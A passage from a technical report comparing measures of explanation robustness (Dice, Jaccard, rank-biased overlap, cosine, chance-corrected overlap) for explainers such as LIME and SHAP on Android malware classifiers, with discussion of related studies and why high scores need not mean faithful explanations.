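Requiring equal signs could raise or lower the robustness score. It can't increase S or D, but D could fall more than S if the same feature often counts towards one family and against another. LIME's score could rise the most because its D is the highest. It would rise from 0.611 to 0.840 if all the features LIME shares between families had opposite signs and none of those it shares within families did.

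### One pair of explanations under eight measures

The SHAP and LEMNA lists for the "malicious" app near the start of this report show how much the choice of measure matters. READ_SMS is first in both lists. SEND_SMS is third in SHAP's list and second in LEMNA's, and no other feature appears in both. SHAP gives the two shared features negative weights, while LEMNA gives them positive ones.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
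|---|---|---|
| Dice | Twice the shared features, divided by the summed lengths | 0.40 |
| Jaccard | Shared features, divided by distinct features across both lists | 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | Features with the same rank in both lists, divided by k | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign, divided by k | 0 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Weighted average of the overlap at every list length up to k | 0.64 |
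| Rank correlation | Agreement on the order of the shared features | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | Cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights | −0.54 |
| Chance-corrected overlap | Overlap beyond chance, divided by the most possible | 0.39 |

The results range from −0.54 to 1. Krishna and colleagues proposed rank agreement, sign agreement, and a stricter measure that requires both to match. The stricter measure would also be 0 here.

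Jaccard equals Dice / (2 − Dice), so the two measures always put pairs of explanations in the same order. They can still rank explainers differently once the tester averages over many pairs. Suppose one explainer's lists of five features always share three features within a class, while a second explainer's lists are identical in half the pairs and share nothing in the other half. If D is 0 for both, the first explainer scores higher under Dice (0.6 versus 0.5) but lower under Jaccard (0.43 versus 0.5).

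Such a reversal could not remove LIME from first place on the 36 families. The average Jaccard coefficient is at most the average Dice coefficient and at least the value the formula gives for that average. LIME's Jaccard score would therefore be at least 0.49, while SHAP's would be at most 0.40 and the others' at most 0.31. The published averages do not determine the order of the other four methods.

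**Rank-biased overlap** gives more weight to agreement near the top. *Quantifying True Robustness* gives the formula as

RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A(d), adding up over d = 1 to k

Here A(d) is the share of the top d features that the two lists have in common, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the lists. For SHAP and LEMNA, A(1) to A(5) are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4. With p = 0.9, the sum is 0.26. Two identical lists of five would get 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, so the table shows the sum divided by this maximum.

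For lists of equal length, A(d) is the Dice coefficient at k = d. A robustness score based on rank-biased overlap is therefore a weighted average of the ordinary scores at each k, provided each shorter list is the beginning of the longer one. With p = 0.5 and lists of five, the score at k = 1 gets 52% of the weight. LIME's score falls as k rises, while the scores of Anchor, LORE and LEMNA hardly change, so rank-biased overlap would probably widen LIME's lead over those three.

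Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap partly because it can compare lists that differ in features or length. In their simulation with 50,000 orderings of 50 features, the other measures returned a similarity of zero for more than half the orderings.

However, features with equal weights are tied in the ranking. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi, 2024) shows that scores can change substantially when the formula accounts for ties instead of breaking them arbitrarily. Anchor and LORE produce rules whose conditions have no weights. A tester could treat all the conditions in a rule as tied, but the score would then depend on how the measure handles ties.

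**Rank correlation** compares two rankings of the same items. Spearman's version is 1 − 6 × Σ δ² / (n × (n² − 1)), where δ is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. If two explanations rank five features identically except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 0.9. If the order is fully reversed, it is −1.

Short lists seldom contain the same features, and comparing only the shared ones can be misleading. For example, the SHAP and LEMNA lists share only two features, but because these appear in the same order, the correlation between the lists is 1.

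Using all 295 features avoids this but gives the unimportant ones too much influence. If two rankings have the same top five in the same order and the other 290 in random order, the expected correlation is only 0.05. If the top five swap places with the next five and the rest stay the same, the correlation exceeds 0.999, although the top-five lists have no features in common. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* also uses pairwise rank agreement, which is based on whether two explanations put each pair of features in the same order. It has the same weakness when applied to all the features.

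**Cosine similarity** uses the weights and their signs:

cos(u, v) = Σ u_j × v_j / (|u| × |v|), adding up over every feature j

Here u_j and v_j are the weights of feature j in the two explanations, and |u| is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in u. The result for SHAP and LEMNA is negative because each shared feature has opposite signs in the two explanations. Similarities can now go down to −1, so S − D can range from −2 to 2. Its values are therefore not comparable with scores based on Dice.

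Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Sevillano-García and colleagues propose a variant that divides each explanation's weights by the largest, then reduces the similarity when one explanation has larger weights than the other. For SHAP and LEMNA, this changes the value from −0.54 to −0.32. They use both measures to compare repeated explanations of one input, but the formulas work equally well for explanations of different inputs. Neither measure can compare rules, because rules have no weights.

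In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn that top-k overlap and rank correlations may penalise changes in explanations unfairly. They instead measure the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights. This distance depends on the scale of the weights, which differs greatly between explainers. For the "malicious" app, LEMNA's weights are about 14 times as large as LIME's overall. At those scales, two LIME lists with no features in common would be as close as two LEMNA lists with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The tester would have to rescale the weights before using the distance to rank explainers.

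### Correcting for chance

Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, describe a measure that subtracts the overlap expected from random choices. For two lists of k features out of d, it is

corrected similarity = (shared features − k² / d) / (k − k² / d)

After the correction, random lists have an expected similarity of 0, and identical lists have a similarity of 1. SHAP and LEMNA share two features out of five, so with d = 295 their corrected similarity is 0.39, compared with 0.40 uncorrected. If the classifier used only 10 features, two random lists of five would share 2.5 on average. Sharing two would then be fewer than expected by chance, and the corrected similarity would be −0.2.

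Chance correction cannot change the ranking of explainers that return lists of the same length. It subtracts the same amount from S and D, which cancels out, and then divides the robustness score by 1 − k / d. LIME's score would rise from 0.611 to 0.622 at k = 5. The correction matters when a tester reports S alone or compares classifiers with very different numbers of features. It could also affect rules, since the expected overlap depends on their length.

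The formula assumes that an explainer choosing at random would pick every feature equally often. Real explainers return some features far more often than others, so D can serve as a more realistic baseline. Replacing k / d with D in the corrected formula gives (S − D) / (1 − D) for the average within-class similarity, which is the silhouette-like version in the first table.

### Features that can stand in for each other

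All the overlap measures above count only identical features as matches, so they can understate agreement when several features carry nearly the same information.

An explanation of an image classifier's decision can give a weight to every pixel, so moving a highlight by one pixel may eliminate the overlap between two explanations without any change a person would notice. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023, published at AAAI 2024), Kamath, Mittal and colleagues therefore also counted a top pixel as matched if it was next to a top pixel in the other explanation. They altered images slightly to disrupt the explanations and compared the top 100 pixels before and after. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), the overlap was near 40% with exact matching and above 90% with neighbours included.

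Part of this increase would occur even for unrelated explanations, because an MNIST image has only 784 pixels. If the top 100 pixels were scattered at random, the expected overlap would be about 13% with exact matching but roughly 70% if neighbouring pixels also counted. Important pixels tend to cluster, which makes accidental matches less common, so 70% is probably too high a baseline. Even with that baseline, the overlap corrected for chance would rise from about 0.3 to 0.67, so exact matching did miss real agreement.

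*Quantifying True Robustness* applies a similar idea to words. In one example, someone describes feeling "really sick" and "worried" about a rash, and these words are changed to "real sickly" and "alarmed". The explanations before and after the change had a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. Giving partial credit for synonyms raised the score to 0.64.

The paper tested this on texts in which an algorithm had replaced words with synonyms to change the explanation but not the predicted label. For descriptions of medical symptoms, it counted such an attack as successful if the similarity fell below 50%. Under Jaccard, 98% of the attacks succeeded before the adjustment and 8% after it. Under rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, the rate was 24% both before and after, probably because most of the replaced words were low on the list, where they have little weight.

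Some decrease in the success rate was inevitable, because credit for synonyms can only raise the similarity. The algorithm was also designed to lower the unadjusted measure, and one designed to lower the adjusted measure would presumably have succeeded more often. The size of the decrease also depended on how synonyms were identified. Averaged over four thresholds, the success rate under Jaccard fell from 64% to 8% when synonymy was based on how words are used in tweets, but only to 28% when it was based on a thesaurus.

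Tabular data has a similar problem when features are correlated. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) shows that when a method repeatedly selects features from random subsets of a dataset, near-substitutes "split the vote", so each is selected less often than some features that are less useful for prediction. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) argues for continuous measures of similarity in such cases, instead of a choice between same and different.

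Bommert and Rahnenführer treat two features as either interchangeable or not, and let the user set the similarity threshold above which they count as interchangeable. They first count the exact matches, then pair up as many of the remaining interchangeable features as possible, using each only once. Suppose one list contains SEND_SMS, READ_SMS and getDeviceId, and another contains sendTextMessage, READ_SMS and addView. The exact similarity is 0.33. If SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage count as interchangeable, it rises to 0.67, before any correction for chance.

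Matching each feature only once prevents inflated scores. An earlier measure lacks this restriction, so a long list of near-duplicates can match a single feature in the other list and receive the maximum score. Bommert and Rahnenführer compared the measures on all 16,384 possible pairs of feature sets drawn from seven features. They found that the earlier measure often gave higher values to pairs that were already rated as similar, and that the one adjusted measure without chance correction behaved very differently from the rest. The expected overlap used in this correction depends on which features are interchangeable, so they estimate it from many random lists.

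For Android malware, this kind of matching could narrow LIME's lead. LIME's S is already 0.840, so it has little room to rise, while SHAP, LORE and LEMNA may be losing matches because they choose differently between features such as SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage. But D would rise too, since many families send text messages. The published averages do not show which effect would be larger.

Treating the two features as interchangeable also discards information. An app can request permission to send messages without calling the function that sends them, and an analyst may need to know which feature the classifier relied on. The tester should therefore use the training data to decide which features are interchangeable, before seeing any explanations, and report the score with and without the adjustment.

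## Other tests of whether similar inputs get similar explanations

Other researchers have tested whether similar inputs get similar explanations, using different inputs, explanations or comparisons. Some compare real inputs by class, as Fan and colleagues did. Others alter an input, or the dataset behind a whole model, and measure how much the explanation changes. Several call the result "robustness", but the figures have little in common, and for one measure the best possible value is 0.

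### Clusters of explanations

*Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) proposed a set of axioms for judging explainers, two years before Fan and colleagues proposed their score. At the time, researchers mostly compared explainers by showing people explanations and asking them questions. Axioms allow a comparison without such surveys. Honegger applied the axioms to LIME and SHAP on two datasets, one of house prices in the Seattle area and one of failures in machine components.

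One of the axioms is called stability, but it concerns different inputs to one model, so it is closer to what Fan and colleagues call robustness. The test depends on whether the model predicts numbers or classes. Honegger used a rank correlation for house prices and compared clusters for machine failures.

A rank correlation can show whether inputs that are further apart also get explanations that are further apart. Suppose three pairs of houses have input distances of 1, 2 and 3, and explanation distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The two rankings agree except that the last two pairs are swapped, so Spearman's correlation is 0.5. This kind of test works without classes but requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs.

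In a cluster test, a program groups the explanations by similarity without using the labels, and the tester checks whether the clusters match the predicted classes. Suppose a classifier labels 100 apps fakeinst and 100 golddream, and one cluster contains the explanations of 90 fakeinst apps and 10 golddream apps. The cluster and the fakeinst class share 90 of the 110 apps that belong to either, so their Jaccard coefficient is 0.82.

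Like the robustness score, a cluster test penalises explanations that are scattered within a class and explanations that are the same for every class. However, its result depends on the clustering method and often on the chosen number of clusters. Averaging similarities within and between classes avoids both choices.

### A ratio of differences between heatmaps

Lin and Chang compared explainers for a classifier of greyscale images of malware files. The classifier combines three neural networks and assigned 97.2% of the test images to the correct one of 25 families. Each explanation is a heatmap that gives every pixel a relevance between 0 and 255. The tester keeps only pixels with a relevance of at least a threshold τ, so raising τ shortens the explanation, much as lowering k shortens a list.

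For two images x and y, the formula compares relevance pixel by pixel:

diff(x, y) = Σ |h_x(r) − h_y(r)| + Σ |h_x(s)|

Here h_x(r) is the relevance of pixel r in the heatmap for x. The sum over r covers the pixels that both heatmaps keep, and the sum over s covers the rest. The robustness of the explainer is then a ratio:

RB = (average diff for pairs with the same predicted label) / (average diff for pairs with different predicted labels)

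Lin and Chang call the quantity in the first formula "sim", but it measures difference, so identical heatmaps get 0. A good explainer produces small differences within families and large ones between them, so a lower ratio is better. A ratio of 0 means all heatmaps within a family are identical, and a ratio of 1 means heatmaps differ as much within families as between them.

Taken literally, the formula can give different results for the same pair depending on the order of the inputs. Suppose the heatmap for x keeps pixel A with a relevance of 200 and pixel B with 150, while the heatmap for y keeps A with 180 and C with 240. If discarded pixels count as 0, diff(x, y) is 20 + 150 = 170, but diff(y, x) is 20 + 240 = 260. Averaging the two results would remove the dependence on order.

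The table shows 9 of the 12 explainers. The averages cover six thresholds from 10 to 250.

| Explainer | τ = 10 | τ = 250 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.426 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| SHAP | 0.498 | 0.428 | 0.451 |
| EDTD-W | 0.493 | 0.432 | 0.456 |
| Occlusion analysis | 0.592 | 0.430 | 0.511 |
| LIME | 0.808 | 0.477 | 0.638 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 | 0.649 | 0.728 |
| EDTD-C | 0.833 | 0.616 | 0.731 |
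| Gradient | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.810 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.817 |

SHAP does better than LIME at all six thresholds, the reverse of their order on Android malware. The switch from subtraction to a ratio does not explain this, because LIME would still be well ahead on the Android data under the same ratio. If we measure the difference between two lists as 1 minus the Dice coefficient, the ratio for the 36 Android families is (1 − S) / (1 − D), which is 0.21 for LIME and 0.61 for SHAP.

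The reversal more likely comes from how the explainers treat images. LIME highlights patches of pixels, so if one patch enters or leaves the explanation, the heatmap changes across the entire patch. LIME's disadvantage also shrinks as the threshold rises, from 0.31 at τ = 10 to 0.05 at τ = 250. This partly resembles the Android results, where LIME did best with short lists. Lin and Chang attribute the general improvement at high thresholds to the removal of noisy, low-relevance pixels.

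The method with the best score multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in that pixel. The method's heatmaps closely follow the texture of the original image. Images within a family look alike in this dataset, so an explainer can score well just by reproducing part of its input.

The two versions of EDTD, a method that Lin and Chang designed themselves, cast some doubt on the figures. Both trace the output back through the three networks and combine the resulting relevance scores. EDTD-C weights the networks equally, while EDTD-W weights them by accuracy. Because the accuracies are 91.6%, 90.3% and 85.6%, the weights in EDTD-W are also nearly equal, at 34.3%, 33.7% and 32.0%. The two versions should therefore produce almost the same heatmaps, yet their average ratios are 0.731 and 0.456. Either the measure is extremely sensitive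 to small differences or something else changed between the two versions. Until this gap is explained, smaller gaps, such as the one between SHAP and occlusion analysis, mean little.

### Rewritten versions of vulnerable code

Hu and colleagues studied classifiers that represent program code as a graph to detect security flaws. They rewrote each vulnerable function in ways that should not affect the flaw, rather than comparing different flaws of the same class. A tool called CloneGen made four new versions of each function by applying 1, 5, 10 or 15 kinds of change. The mildest version only renames the variables. Later changes include turning "for" loops into "while" loops, reordering independent statements and inserting junk code.

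The robustness for one function x is its average similarity to the n rewritten versions:

R(x) = (1 / n) × Σ sim(x, x′), adding up over every rewritten version x′

The similarity is again the Dice coefficient, and the final score averages R(x) over all the functions. Hu and colleagues included a function only if the classifier correctly detected the flaw in the original and in all four rewritten versions. For one buffer overflow, the explainer PGExplainer selected eight lines before the variables were renamed and eight afterwards. Seven lines were in both sets, so the similarity was 0.875.

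Most results were much lower. Across six explainers and four classifiers, no average exceeded 0.61, even when only the variable names had changed. PGExplainer did best, scoring above 0.60 after renaming and above 0.35 after all 15 kinds of change. GNNExplainer did worst, scoring below 0.25 and below 0.10 in the same two cases. Scores fell only slightly over the first ten kinds of change, which barely affect the graph, then dropped sharply when the changes began to add nodes and edges.

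These figures are for explanations that contain 20% of a graph's nodes, so two random explanations of the same graph would have an expected similarity of 0.20. GNNExplainer was therefore barely better than chance after renaming, and its score after 15 changes was below that baseline. Adding nodes lowers the baseline, but even if every original node survived, the rewritten graph would need more than three times as many nodes as the original to bring the baseline below 0.10. Inserted code may also have moved later lines that the comparison then failed to match correctly, in which case the low scores would partly reflect matching errors.

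PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both alter the graph, but PGExplainer learns which connections matter from many functions at once, while GNNExplainer starts again for each function. Hu and colleagues think this explains the gap between them. This explanation also fits the idea that LIME does well on Android malware because it describes how the classifier recognises a family in general. In their abstract, Hu and colleagues say that a different group of methods, those that use the classifier's internal structure, explain similar flaws more consistently. This does not match the results, in which PGExplainer came first and the methods in that group scored about the same as one another.

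The score has no counterpart to D, so an explainer that always selected the first few lines of a function could score close to 1 after renaming, whatever the flaw. PGExplainer had higher robustness but was among the least effective of the six explainers at finding the lines related to the flaw.

### Rules and rankings for a whole model

For methods that explain a whole model, Li and Gadyatskaya compared the rules extracted from overlapping groups of apps. They had 3,580 apps, half of them malicious, and used groups of 2,000. Each group started 10 apps after the previous one, so neighbouring groups shared 1,990 apps. If R_i is the set of rules from group i, the score is

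rob = (1 / t) × Σ sim(R_i, R_(i+1)), adding up over t pairs of neighbouring groups

SIRUS produced 55 rules and scored 95.56%. The other four methods, inTrees, deepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE, produced 2 to 12 rules and scored 0%, so neighbouring groups never shared a rule.

The score of 0% may be partly due to the length of the rules. If two rules match only when all their conditions match, longer rules are less likely to match. For example, if each condition independently had a 95% chance of reappearing, a rule with two conditions would reappear 90% of the time, and a rule with 100 conditions 0.6% of the time. SIRUS's rules use fewer than three features each, and ECLAIRE's use more than 100. Comparing conditions instead of whole rules might have shown considerable agreement.

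The 0% scores are also weak evidence about the effect of changing the apps. Li and Gadyatskaya tested stability separately by running each method repeatedly, and the same four methods scored 0% there too. These methods' rules already differed from run to run, so they could hardly have stayed the same from group to group. SIRUS scored 96.15% for stability, only 0.59 points more than for robustness, so replacing 10 apps in a group of 2,000 had almost no effect on its score.

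This test is much easier to pass than the original, so SIRUS's score cannot be compared with LIME's 0.611. Neighbouring groups share 99.5% of their apps, and because the test has no between-class term, a method that produced the same 55 rules for every group would score 100%.

Yu (2024), in *Explainable AI in Android Malware Detection*, adapted this approach to four methods that rank features by their influence on a model across a whole dataset: accumulated local effects (ALE), partial dependence, partial-dependence variance and the Morris method. Yu took the 30 features each method ranked highest, altered the values of 30 others, and ranked the features again. The score is the Dice coefficient of the two top-30 lists. For comparison, Yu also tested stability by rerunning the methods on unaltered data with different random seeds.

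The table gives the lowest and highest results across four types of classifier and all the settings Yu tried.

| Method | Similarity between reruns | Similarity after altering 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 77–100% | 75–99% |
| Partial dependence | 87–100% | 86–99% |
| Partial-dependence variance | 17–100% | 17–39% |
| Morris | 70–97% | 92–96% |

Yu reports the highest overall robustness for the Morris method, at 95%. This figure averages the method's best result on each classifier, and the same calculation gives about 94% for ALE and 93% for partial dependence. These gaps are too small to establish a ranking, particularly as the best setting could differ between classifiers.

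Partial-dependence variance is clearly worse than the other three, but the reason is uncertain. Yu concludes that it is extremely sensitive to small changes in the data. On three of the four classifiers, however, agreement between reruns on unaltered data was only 17–22%, no better than with altered data. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, was the only classifier where the reruns agreed perfectly and agreement was much lower with altered data.

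The Morris method shows the opposite pattern. On a random forest, its reruns agreed by only 70–72%, but its lists before and after the alteration agreed by 94–96%. Altering the data cannot make a method more consistent, so the reruns must have varied something that stayed fixed in the other test, possibly the random seed. Subtracting one column from the other therefore does not give the effect of the alteration.

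Like Li and Gadyatskaya, Yu doesn't subtract a between-class term. The test is also fairly lenient, because it alters only features outside the top 30. If the model barely uses those features, the ranking of the top 30 should change little.

### Scores for small changes to one input

Several tests measure the largest change that small edits to one input cause in its explanation. Here e(x) is the full list of feature weights in the explanation of x, and |e(x) − e(y)| is the straight-line distance between the lists for x and y.

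The **local Lipschitz estimate** is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max |e(x) − e(y)| / |x − y|, over every altered input y close to x

Its name comes from the Lipschitz condition in mathematics, which limits how fast a function can change. **Maximum sensitivity** leaves out the division:

M(x) = max |e(x) − e(y)|, over every y within a distance r of x

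**Relative stability** uses proportional changes instead of absolute ones:

RS(x) = max |(e(x) − e(y)) / e(x)| / max(|(x − y) / x|, c), over every nearby y with the same predicted label

The divisions by e(x) and x apply to each feature separately, and c is a small positive number that keeps the denominator above zero. All three measures have a best value of 0 and no fixed upper limit.

The earlier SHAP example shows how these tests work. For an app with both SEND_SMS and sendTextMessage, each feature has a Shapley value of 0.35. If the tester removes sendTextMessage, its value falls to 0 and the value of SEND_SMS rises to 0.6.

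The distance between the two explanations is √(0.25² + 0.35²) = 0.43. The inputs differ in one yes-or-no feature, so their distance is 1. If this is the worst change the tester finds, the local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity are both 0.43. Relative stability is higher, at 1.23, because the value of SEND_SMS changes by 71% and the value of sendTextMessage by 100%.

The classifier needs only one of the two features to be fairly confident, so SEND_SMS matters more when it is the only one present, and the Shapley values correctly reflect this. All three measures count this difference as instability. A low value is desirable only if the classifier itself treats the two inputs in nearly the same way.

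A variant of relative stability partly addresses this by dividing by the change in the classifier's output instead of the change in the input. A large change in the explanation then counts for less if the output also changes a lot. In the example, though, the probability falls by only 0.1, so the result rises to 12.3. The variant would still penalise SHAP, because what the classifier depends on can change considerably while its output barely changes.

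Yes-or-no features also cause a problem for relative stability. If the tester starts with the app that lacks sendTextMessage, both the feature and its Shapley value are 0, and the formula divides by zero. The tester has to replace these zeros with small numbers, and the result can depend heavily on the numbers chosen. Since any app lacks many of the 295 Android features, this problem would arise constantly.

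The local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity do not divide by individual features. But both use the straight-line distance between weights, so the tester has to rescale the weights before comparing explainers. Relative stability does not need rescaling, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves it unchanged.

These tests also take more computation than the class-based score, which needs only one explanation per app. An Android app has 295 neighbours that differ in one feature and 43,365 that differ in two. At the speeds Fan and colleagues report, explaining the 295 nearest neighbours of one app would take LIME about 5 minutes and LORE about 15 hours. In practice, a tester would have to sample the neighbours, which can only lower the estimate because the worst one may not be in the sample.

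### Why the rankings can differ

An explainer can do well when apps are compared by family and badly when a tester alters one app, partly because of random error. Suppose two runs of an explainer on the same input typically give weights that are 0.05 apart. If the tester changes a continuous feature, such as a temperature, by 0.001, random error alone will make the local Lipschitz estimate around 50. For yes-or-no features, the smallest possible distance is 1, so the same error contributes only about 0.05. Taking the maximum over many altered inputs also tends to pick out the cases with the largest errors.

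Comparing top-k lists by family is much less sensitive to this kind of error. If the five most important features have weights between 0.2 and 0.4 and all the others have weights below 0.1, an error of 0.02 in every weight leaves the top five unchanged, so the Dice coefficient stays at 1.

Conversely, the Dice coefficient can fall when the weights barely change. If the fifth and sixth features have weights of 0.101 and 0.100, a change of 0.001 in each can make them swap places. The two lists of weights are then only about 0.001 apart, but the Dice coefficient for the top five falls from 1 to 0.8.

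These effects can reverse a ranking. For example, suppose a family has 100 apps, 50 of each of two variants, and its explanations share no features with those of any other family. Explainer P always lists the same five features, with small random errors in their weights. Explainer Q has no random error but lists five features for one variant and five entirely different ones for the other.

| | Explainer P | Explainer Q |
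|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within the family (S) | 1 | 0.49 |
| Average similarity to other families (D) | 0 | 0 |
| Robustness score | 1 | 0.49 |
| Change in weights after switching an unused feature | about 0.05 | 0 |

Explainer P has twice the robustness score of explainer Q but does worse when the tester changes a feature that the classifier ignores. Both results are correct. Q could even be more accurate if the classifier recognises the two variants by different features.

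LIME resembles P in some ways, since its weights vary slightly from run to run but its top features stay much the same across a family. SHAP's explanations differ more within a family. SHAP could therefore plausibly score higher than LIME on altered inputs and far lower on the 36 Android families.

Yu describes a related test on Android malware, which adds features that hardly vary between apps, retrains the classifier and checks whether an app's explanation stays the same. The soundness rate, which measures this, was 97.4% for SHAP, 96.3% for EDC (a method that looks for features whose removal changes the label), 96.1% for LIME and 83.6% for Anchor. SHAP scored only slightly higher than LIME, and Yu appears to have explained a single app with 20 different random seeds.

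The percentages also overstate how similar the explanations were. A quarter of the soundness rate depends on keeping the added features out of the explanation, which all four explainers did. The rest depends on the overlap between the old and new lists, but the formula gives half credit for a feature that appears in only one of them. Two lists with nothing in common would therefore score 62.5%. Converted to average Jaccard coefficients, the results are 0.93 for SHAP, 0.90 for LIME and 0.56 for Anchor. The gap between SHAP and LIME remains small, but Anchor's explanations changed substantially.

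A tester could connect the two kinds of test by sorting pairs of real apps by how many features they differ in. Within each family, the tester would average the similarity of explanations for pairs that differ in 1 to 5 features, then for pairs that differ in 6 to 20, and so on. An explainer with random error would have low similarity even for the closest pairs, while one that responds to variants within a family would have high similarity for close pairs and lower similarity for distant ones. The tester could reuse the explanations produced for the robustness score and would not need to invent any apps.

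## What a high score shows about an explanation

The robustness score compares explanations only with one another, not with the classifier, so a high score does not show how faithfully an explanation reports what the classifier relied on. An explainer can get the maximum score without examining the input, and a perfectly faithful explainer can score low.

### An explainer that looks up the label

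An explainer can score 1 by returning one fixed list of features per family, although returning the same list for every app scores 0. Suppose an explainer stores five features for each of the 36 malware families and returns the list for whichever family the classifier predicts. If no two lists share a feature, which requires 180 of the 295 features, S is 1, D is 0 and the robustness score is 1. LIME, the highest-scoring of the five real explainers, scored 0.611.

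Arbitrary lists of features can get a score of 1. For example, someone could sort the features alphabetically and assign the first five to one family and the next five to another. The explanation for a fakeinst app might then consist of functions that the app never calls.

The lists could also be good summaries of the features the classifier relies on most for each family. Such summaries would be useful, but they would not explain individual decisions. Every app labelled fakeinst would get the same list, including a golddream app that the classifier had mistaken for fakeinst, and the list would not show what caused the mistake.

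Some real methods can drift towards this behaviour during training. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examines methods that jointly train a selector, which picks a few features of each input, and a predictor, which predicts the label from those features alone. If the labels contain no noise and there are at least as many features as classes, the selector can encode the label in its choice of a single feature. For example, it could classify the input itself, then select the first feature for fakeinst and the second for golddream. The predictor can then identify the label from which feature was selected, without using the feature's value. With k = 1, these explanations would have a robustness score of 1.

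*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) notes that such leaks produce unrealistically high accuracy whether or not the selected features are relevant. The features left out can also leak information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) proves that a predictor can sometimes reduce its error by using the fact that a feature is hidden as evidence about that feature's value.

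LIME and the other four explainers in the malware study do not train a selector, so these results do not show that they leak labels. But the results do matter for Fan and colleagues' suggestion that designers could improve explainers by building the evaluation metrics into them. An explainer trained to maximise the robustness score could get the best possible score by looking up the label.

A milder version of the problem is leaving out evidence against the label. *Don't be fooled* (2023) shows that an explanation built around the predicted class can omit features that do not support it, which makes the class seem more likely than it is. Such omissions can raise the robustness score. If one fakeinst app has an unusual feature that counted against the label, listing that feature makes the app's explanation less similar to those of the rest of the family, while listing SEND_SMS instead probably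 makes it more similar.

### The edge-detector objection

Fan and colleagues point out that an explainer could score well without explaining anything. Their example is an edge detector, which highlights sharp transitions in an image. It needs no training and does not use the classifier, yet they say it would achieve very high stability and robustness.

This is clearly true of stability, because retraining the classifier has no effect on the edges in an image. It is less clear for robustness as they define it, because two photographs of cats usually have edges in different places, so S could be low and barely higher than D. An edge detector would score well only if images of the same class had similar layouts and images of different classes did not.

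A closer equivalent for Android apps would be an explainer that lists the rarest features in each app. Apps in one family tend to share unusual features, so the lists would probably overlap more within families than between them, even though the explainer does not use the classifier. Fan and colleagues do not report such a baseline. It would show how much of LIME's score could come from the resemblance between apps in a family alone.

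The effectiveness test was added to catch explainers that ignore the classifier. It alters the reported features and checks whether the predicted label changes. It should catch the alphabetical lists, since altering five arbitrary features will seldom change the label. It is much less reliable against a look-up explainer with well-chosen lists.

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of the apps in a family by SEND_SMS alone and the other 20% by INSTALL_PACKAGES alone, and neither feature appears in the explanations for other families. With k = 1, a look-up explainer that always returns SEND_SMS has a robustness score of 1 and an effectiveness of 0.8. A faithful explainer returns the right feature for each app, so its effectiveness is 1, but its robustness score is only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A tester who averaged the two measures would prefer the look-up explainer, with an average of 0.90 against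 0.84, although it returns the wrong feature for one app in five.

The tester could require an effectiveness close to 1, but this would also reject faithful explanations of decisions for which the classifier has more evidence than it needs. Effectiveness also depends on how the tester alters the features. Suppose the look-up explainer returns both features at k = 2. Switching both entries turns an app with only SEND_SMS into one with only INSTALL_PACKAGES, which the classifier still assigns to the same family, so effectiveness is 0, but it is 1 if the tester only removes features that are present.

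### When a faithful explainer scores low

The same example shows that a low score does not imply a bad explanation. More generally, suppose a classifier recognises a class by h unrelated patterns, each of which applies to an equal share of the inputs. A perfectly faithful explainer gives identical explanations to inputs with the same pattern and entirely different ones to the rest. For any input, about 1/h of the others in its class have the same pattern, so

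S ≈ (1/h) × 1 + (1 − 1/h) × 0 = 1/h

The robustness score is S minus D, so it cannot be higher than S. With four patterns in a class of 100 apps, S is 24/99, or about 0.24, which is close to LORE's average on the 36 families. LORE's rules are too erratic for such patterns to fully account for its average, but the average alone does not rule this out.

If the patterns are not equally common, S is the sum of their squared shares. They may also have some features in common. If explanations for different patterns have an average similarity of s, then

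S ≈ 1/h + (1 − 1/h) × s

With four patterns that share two of their five features, s is 0.4 and S rises from 0.25 to 0.55.

The formula also gives a reason to be suspicious of high values. If a family had two unrelated patterns and LIME reported them faithfully, one pattern would have to cover about 91% of the apps to produce LIME's S of 0.840. The random forest's decisions may well be that uniform. If they aren't, LIME's high S is evidence that its explanations omit real differences between decisions.

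A decision tree can use several patterns for one class, because several of its branches can end in the same label. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) describes a tree that first checks whether an input's second feature is above or below 3. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, where the tree may check completely different features. Faithful explanations of the two decisions should therefore differ, even though the inputs are almost the same. The paper concludes that robustness generally conflicts with correctness.

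The conflict arises in fewer cases with the class-based score than with tests that alter an input slightly. If the two branches end in different labels, the difference between the explanations lowers D and so raises the score. The difference counts against the explainer only if both branches end in the same label. Maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate penalise the explainer in both cases.

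### The problem of blame

Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, points out that when an explanation does badly on a test, the tester often cannot tell whether the explainer or the model is at fault. For example, LIME might correctly report that an image classifier relied on a bird's body. If the tester hides the body and the classifier still labels the image as a bird, the result counts against LIME, even though the classifier's response to the altered image may be at fault.

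The effectiveness test works in much the same way, so it cannot identify the cause of a low robustness score. The robustness score also depends on the class labels and on how varied each class is. The table shows how each of the four causes could produce an S of about 0.5.

| Cause | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
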